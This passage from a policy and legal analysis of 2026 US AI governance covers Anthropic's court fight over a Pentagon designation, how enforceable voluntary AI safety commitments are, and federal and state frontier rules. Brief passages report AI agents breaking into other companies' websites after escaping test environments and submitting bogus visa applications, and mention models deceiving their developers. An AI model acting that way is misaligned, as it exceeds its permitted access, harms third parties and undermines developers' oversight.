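It is less clear how far the duty extends to contractors that have received no specific instruction. Steptoe reported on 19 October that the Pentagon had still not posted a formal exclusion order on the System for Award Management, the government's website for contractors. Steptoe considers that step necessary to apply the exclusion broadly. The advice in National Law Review nevertheless refers to a "FASCSA order" as if contractors were already bound by one. A contractor whose contract or contracting officer mentions the ban plainly has to follow it.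 One that has heard nothing has a better argument that it has no duty yet, but may prefer to comply anyway to avoid a dispute with its largest customer.

Steptoe also questions the Pentagon's suggestion that contractors may not use Anthropic's products on certain systems, even for work unrelated to a federal contract. Such a ban may go beyond what FASCSA allows, because the Act gives agencies power over their own procurement. The D.C. Circuit's ruling on the designation does not settle whether it does.

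### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for the three judges to reconsider or, failing that, for all the court's active judges to rehear the case en banc. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the majority gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth bypassed the notice Congress required, that the ruling conflicts with the court's own decisions on due process, and that the majority ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

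Anthropic has had far more outside support than the government. Before the September ruling, 15 groups of outsiders filed briefs on its side. They included 149 former judges, retired military leaders, civil liberties organisations, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in their personal capacity. CCIA joined one of these briefs and later criticised the ruling as a threat to technology suppliers. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full court to take the case a week after the petition.

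The government's only outside supporter before the September ruling was Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump. Responding to Lin's decision in August, he agreed that officials cannot end a court's review just by mentioning national security. But he said in an AFPI statement that a company embedded in military systems could not expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a Trump-aligned think tank, apparently AFPI, opposed a rehearing in November and cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI.

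The government filed its opposition on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance for the full court to settle (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The argument is hard to accept for the reading of "manipulate", which could apply to any supplier of restricted software. It is more persuasive for the retaliation claim, which depends heavily on the facts of one dispute.

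Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. These cases show that the judges are willing to reverse such rulings, but to estimate the odds, one would also need to know how many similar rulings the full court left alone. Appeals courts turn down most requests of this kind, and judges may be more reluctant than usual when the subject is military equipment.

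There are better reasons to expect a rehearing. The judges were divided, and the question is new. Because FASCSA sends every challenge to the D.C. Circuit, no other appeals court can interpret section 4713 differently. If the full court declines to rehear the case, only the Supreme Court or Congress can correct a mistake. The government's response to the petition is also a small sign, because under the federal rules a party normally responds only when the court asks it to, and courts rarely grant a rehearing without first requesting a response.

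A majority of the active judges would have to vote for a rehearing, and they could still rule for the Pentagon afterwards. They could also adopt Henderson's reading of the statute, which would decide the case for Anthropic, and leave the retaliation claim undecided. A rehearing would not by itself suspend the designation, so contractors would have to keep complying meanwhile. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

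## How binding the voluntary arrangements are

A developer that breaks one of the government's voluntary AI arrangements faces no penalty under the arrangement itself, as far as the published terms show. It may face a penalty under another law if it misled customers or investors about what it was doing. Officials also have powers unrelated to these arrangements that some lawyers think make it hard for a company to refuse.

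| | White House commitments of 2023 | CAISI testing agreements | 30-day review | The Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who promised what | Sixteen companies: eight safety practices, including tests before release | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI: access to models before and after release | Unnamed developers: may offer a covered model up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI: internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee |
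| Is the text public? | Yes | No, only a summary | The order is; the framework is not | Yes |
| Who checks | Nobody in particular | CAISI tests the models; no known check on whether companies keep to the terms | Officials from several agencies examine the model | An auditor the company hires and a committee of its directors |
| What follows a breach | No penalty | None disclosed | None in the order | No legal penalty |
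| How a company leaves | No procedure; the pledges last until regulations replace them | Not disclosed, but participation is voluntary | By not offering its next model | No procedure |

The 2023 voluntary commitments outlasted the Biden administration, which obtained them. Apple became the sixteenth company to make them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how well the companies kept their word, notes that Trump did not cancel the commitments when he revoked Biden's order. Microsoft and Amazon are therefore still on record as promising to test for dangerous capabilities, although neither signed the Accord. xAI signed the Accord but never made the 2023 commitments.

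House Speaker Mike Johnson described the Accord as "commitments that are voluntary on behalf of the industry", according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). That is more accurate than Trump's description of it as "almost like a constitution", quoted in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. El Cronista noted that when Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in early October, nothing the White House had released gave the force a role in enforcing the Accord. Two weeks later the force's head, Jay Clayton, said the government had to make sure the companies acted on their commitments, and proposed doing so through open communication with them, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

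The first dated steps are due on 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), so no signatory could have missed one by early December.

### Deceptive statements and the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company advertises a voluntary promise and doesn't keep it, the FTC can treat the advertisement as deceptive. In 2012, for example, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises to users, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. The large penalty came only after the second violation because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement.

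The same approach could work for some AI promises. Suppose a signatory of the Accord told customers in February 2027 that an independent auditor had approved its safety controls, when the auditor had only just started. The FTC could argue that the statement misled customers about something that mattered to their choice of product. The case would be harder to make if the company had said only that it "will aim" to hold a board meeting and then held it late. It would be harder still if the company announced it was leaving the Accord, because customers would then know that its commitments no longer applied.

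The FTC would have weaker grounds to act under the other 2026 arrangements. Developers made their testing agreements with CAISI, not with consumers, and the terms are not public. A developer that quietly stopped sending models to the government would probably not have deceived its customers unless it had told them that officials tested every model.

The FTC opened an inquiry into AI developers in the summer of 2026. An official confirmed it on 30 September, the day after the Accord, and said it concerned possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety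 failures* adds that it asked for marketing materials and planned to seek testimony from top executives. Both outlets relied on an Axios source for these details.

The request for marketing materials suggests that investigators want to compare what the companies told the public with what their models did, as they would at the start of a deception case. But there is no public sign that the FTC is looking at breaches of the voluntary arrangements, and its inquiry began before the Accord existed. No charges were known to have been brought by early December.

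Eight state attorneys general went further and sued OpenAI in the same week as the FTC's demands, claiming that the company had violated consumer protection laws. More states may bring such cases in 2027. In the November elections Democrats, many of whom want closer oversight of AI, won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, according to Lau and colleagues.

### Investors, contracts and prosecutors

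Securities law protects investors in a similar way. A listed company must not mislead them about anything important to the value of its shares, and both the Securities and Exchange Commission and investors can sue if it does. They generally have to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. But when a company first offers its shares, it can be liable for a false statement in its offering documents even if it made an honest mistake.

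At least four of the Accord's six signatories have publicly traded shares: Nvidia, Meta, Google (through its parent, Alphabet) and, since November, Anthropic. If one of them wrote in its annual report that independent directors reviewed its safety controls, and a serious incident then revealed that the directors had never met, shareholders who lost money could have a claim. They could sue over losses from the false statement, but they could not make the company hold the meeting. Nobody appears to have brought such a claim over any of the four arrangements.

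Contracts are easier to enforce, but only for the parties that sign them. Each signatory to the Accord has agreed to hire an auditor by the end of 2026, which will require a contract. If the company then refused to give the auditor the access it had promised, the auditor could sue or resign, but a member of the public could not sue. A large customer such as a bank could protect itself by making compliance with the Accord a term of its own contract with the company. The federal government could do the same, and officials considered making the pre-release review a condition of federal contracts before Trump chose a voluntary version. His administration has used contract terms to control the neutrality and military use of AI models, but is not known to have used them to enforce the four arrangements.

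Criminal law applies to companies whether or not they join the voluntary arrangements. Trump's June order, published in the Federal Register, made hacking cases a priority, including those that involve "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". Clayton has said of such break-ins, "If your product does that, you are responsible." That principle is difficult to apply to the incidents of 2026, because the main federal hacking law punishes intentional access, and a developer whose agents escaped from a badly configured test may not have intended any.

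The companies' promises could still matter to prosecutors. The law firm Bracewell reported in November that the Justice Department's new Super Intelligence Task Force is to write guidance on AI prosecutions and on the "evaluation of compliance measures". A developer able to show it had followed the Accord might hope for more lenient treatment after an accident, which would give companies a legal reason to keep promises that no court can enforce directly.

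### Whether a company can refuse

In the weeks after Trump signed his June order, two law firms doubted that the review was truly optional. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications" in its full title. A legal note carried by Mondaq (2026) predicted that taking part might prove "closer to de facto mandatory in practice", because a developer that stayed out would risk reputational damage and national security scrutiny. Both assessments were forecasts, because officials had not yet written the framework.

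Officials can pressure companies in several ways. They used export controls to take Claude Fable 5 off the market in June. They can also stop buying a company's products, open investigations and influence which customers receive a model early. Sometimes they give instructions without citing a legal power. After Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during tests, Clayton said, "We immediately told Anthropic, you need to get in there and assist". The request was reasonable, since Anthropic had caused the problem, but Clayton did not say what would have happened if the company had declined.

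However, no company is known to have refused to take part and been penalised for it, and such a case would be needed to show that the arrangements are compulsory in practice. CAISI did not name Meta or Amazon among its testing partners in May, and neither is known to have suffered as a result. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and Palantir attended the White House meeting in September but did not sign the Accord, and there are no reports of retaliation against their companies. These cases are weak evidence that companies can safely refuse, because it is unclear whether the White House asked the executives to sign, and AMD and Palantir are not known mainly for building frontier models.

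The 30-day review would be a better test, but the White House has not published a list of participants. A developer could have declined, and officials could have punished or ignored the refusal, without the public knowing.

Most of the companies that have had trouble with the government had cooperated with it. Anthropic had a testing agreement with CAISI and had discussed Mythos with officials before officials imposed export controls on Fable 5. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Accord and received the FTC's demands fifteen days later. In those cases officials were responding to a dangerous capability or an incident, and having volunteered did not protect the company. This weakens the idea that developers volunteer in exchange for being left alone, though a company that had refused might have fared worse.

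The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic came out of a dispute over the terms on which the military could use Claude. Anthropic gave CAISI access to its models throughout, so the Pentagon was not punishing it for avoiding tests, and the designation is not direct evidence of how binding the review is.

The Anthropic dispute is indirect evidence of how binding the arrangements are, because it showed other developers how far officials might go against a company that refused something they considered important. Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions. The D.C. Circuit's ruling has also made the threat of exclusion more credible for companies that sell to the Pentagon. The majority's definition of a supply chain risk covers any supplier that openly trains its model to refuse some tasks, which every major developer does. The defence secretary would still have to justify excluding a company,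 but if it had refused to let the government test its model, that might help him argue that he could not be sure the model was safe to use.

A developer has to weigh this against the drawbacks of taking part. The Congressional Research Service noted that participants might get closer help with security from government agencies, but might also face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-team results. The review hardly matters to a company whose models are well behind the frontier, but one whose next model is good at hacking probably sees refusal as riskier than a month's review.

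The public evidence therefore does not support calling the arrangements compulsory, but "voluntary" leaves out the pressure that uncertainty puts on a company. The company cannot rule out that officials would respond to a refusal by using an unrelated power. It also has less protection than it would under a legal duty. A licensing law would set out what officials could demand and let the company appeal, whereas a company that gives in to an unspoken threat has no decision to challenge in court.

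### How companies kept the 2023 commitments

The best evidence on whether developers keep such promises comes from the 2023 commitments, because outsiders have had time to check them. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models. They answered each question for all sixteen companies, using only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

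On average, the companies met 53% of the criteria. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple, which had joined only five months before the cut-off, did worst with 13%. Five of the six companies that later signed the Accord were in the study. The table gives their scores as percentages.

| Company | Overall | Red-teaming | Security of model weights | Rewards for finding flaws | Public reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
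| OpenAI | 83 | 100 | 67 | 100 | 71 |
| Anthropic | 80 | 100 | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| Google | 77 | 67 | 33 | 50 | 86 |
| Meta | 67 | 67 | 0 | 50 | 71 |
| Nvidia | 50 | 67 | 0 | 0 | 86 |
| Average of all sixteen | 53 | 35 | 17 or 23 | 34 | 64 |

The study gives two averages for the security of model weights because it scores Palantir at zero in the text and 100% in a detailed table. On either average, this was the weakest area. Companies did much better on public reports, partly because every one of them described what its models could do, which also helps to advertise the models.

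A low score does not prove that a company broke a commitment. The researchers gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, but only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish information. A developer might guard its model weights carefully and not disclose how, because the details could help a thief. The low scores on security are therefore weaker evidence of failure than the low scores on rewards for finding flaws, because a reward scheme works only if people know about it.

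Some high scores are also generous. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either and so met most of the criteria automatically. The other eight averaged 84%. Meta received credit for child protection because it partners with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

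The study also cannot show how much the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023. The researchers suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments better. Comparing each company before and after it signed would be more informative, but the study doesn't do this.

One result does suggest that a more formal agreement can help. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing non-public information with the government, and this was because of their 2024 memoranda with the AI Safety Institute. Google and Microsoft would probably have qualified by the same standard after their May 2026 agreements. Unlike a general promise to share information, a memorandum with a named testing office gives a company someone to deliver the model to.

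Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role in the industry, and let the public verify them, for instance through a report after six months. The Accord became more precise in December, when the companies agreed dates. But its commitments are the same for Nvidia, whose main business is chips, as for OpenAI, and it does not require a public progress report, which on a six-month schedule would be due at the end of March 2027.

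### Anthropic's pause pledge

A company can also change a promise openly. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing more capable models. It removed that pledge in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

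A serious argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, frontier development goes on without it, and it loses the chance to influence how others build their models. But a pledge to pause is meant to hold even when pausing would set the developer back, as it would in a close race. The new policy gives Anthropic the most freedom to continue in a close race, which is when its critics would most want it to stop.

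Anthropic made this pledge on its own, outside the four arrangements, so the government had no part in the change. The FTC would also have little to object to, because the company announced the change. On the same day, February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum over military use. The company kept its limits on weapons and surveillance despite serious consequences while it loosened its promise about development, so its firmness on one commitment was a poor predictor of how it would treat another.

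### Federal bills

Some developers have asked for rules they could not change themselves. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). A national law would also bind OpenAI's competitors, and large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, but neither fact makes the proposal wrong.

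The most modest step would be to write CAISI into law. In 2024, committees in both chambers of Congress approved bills to do something similar for its predecessor, the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House. Neither passed before that Congress ended, and CAISI still had no statute of its own in December 2026. A statute would make the office harder to close and might give it a steadier budget, but testing would remain voluntary unless Congress also gave the office power to demand models.

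Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act could go further. According to Lau and colleagues, she was rewriting the bill in November to narrow its effect on state laws and expand the reporting of safety incidents. The new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Trahan will probably have to reintroduce the bill, because any bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

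The new Democratic majorities improve the bill's chances but are too small to pass it alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats, which is up to 31 too few. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, so unless he agrees to the bill, supporters will need enough Republican votes to override a veto.

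A few Republicans are interested. Nathaniel Moran of Texas is one of three leaders of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members. A business group, the Leadership Now Project, has proposed mandatory incident reports, liability rules and a government power to block the release of models that pose catastrophic risks. The power to block a release would be new in American law, since even Biden's order let a developer release a model after reporting that it was dangerous.

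Compulsory reporting may also come through the Super Intelligence Force, which Clayton said in October was considering it. A recommendation from Trump's own task force could win Republican votes that a Democratic bill would not.

### State frontier laws

Binding rules already exist in some states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's reporting rule, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

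| State | Main duties for large frontier developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models; tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Publish safety protocols; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Have safety audits | Enacted |

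California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

The California law turns some voluntary promises into binding ones. A large developer chooses what goes into its safety framework but must then follow it. It must also avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models, so California can act against such statements without relying on general consumer law. The developer can still weaken its framework, for example by removing a pledge to pause, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

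The law also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. As enacted, the definition covers a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophe, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. An agent that broke into another company's website without hurting anyone might not count, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have had no duty under this law to report some of the break-ins that led to the Accord.
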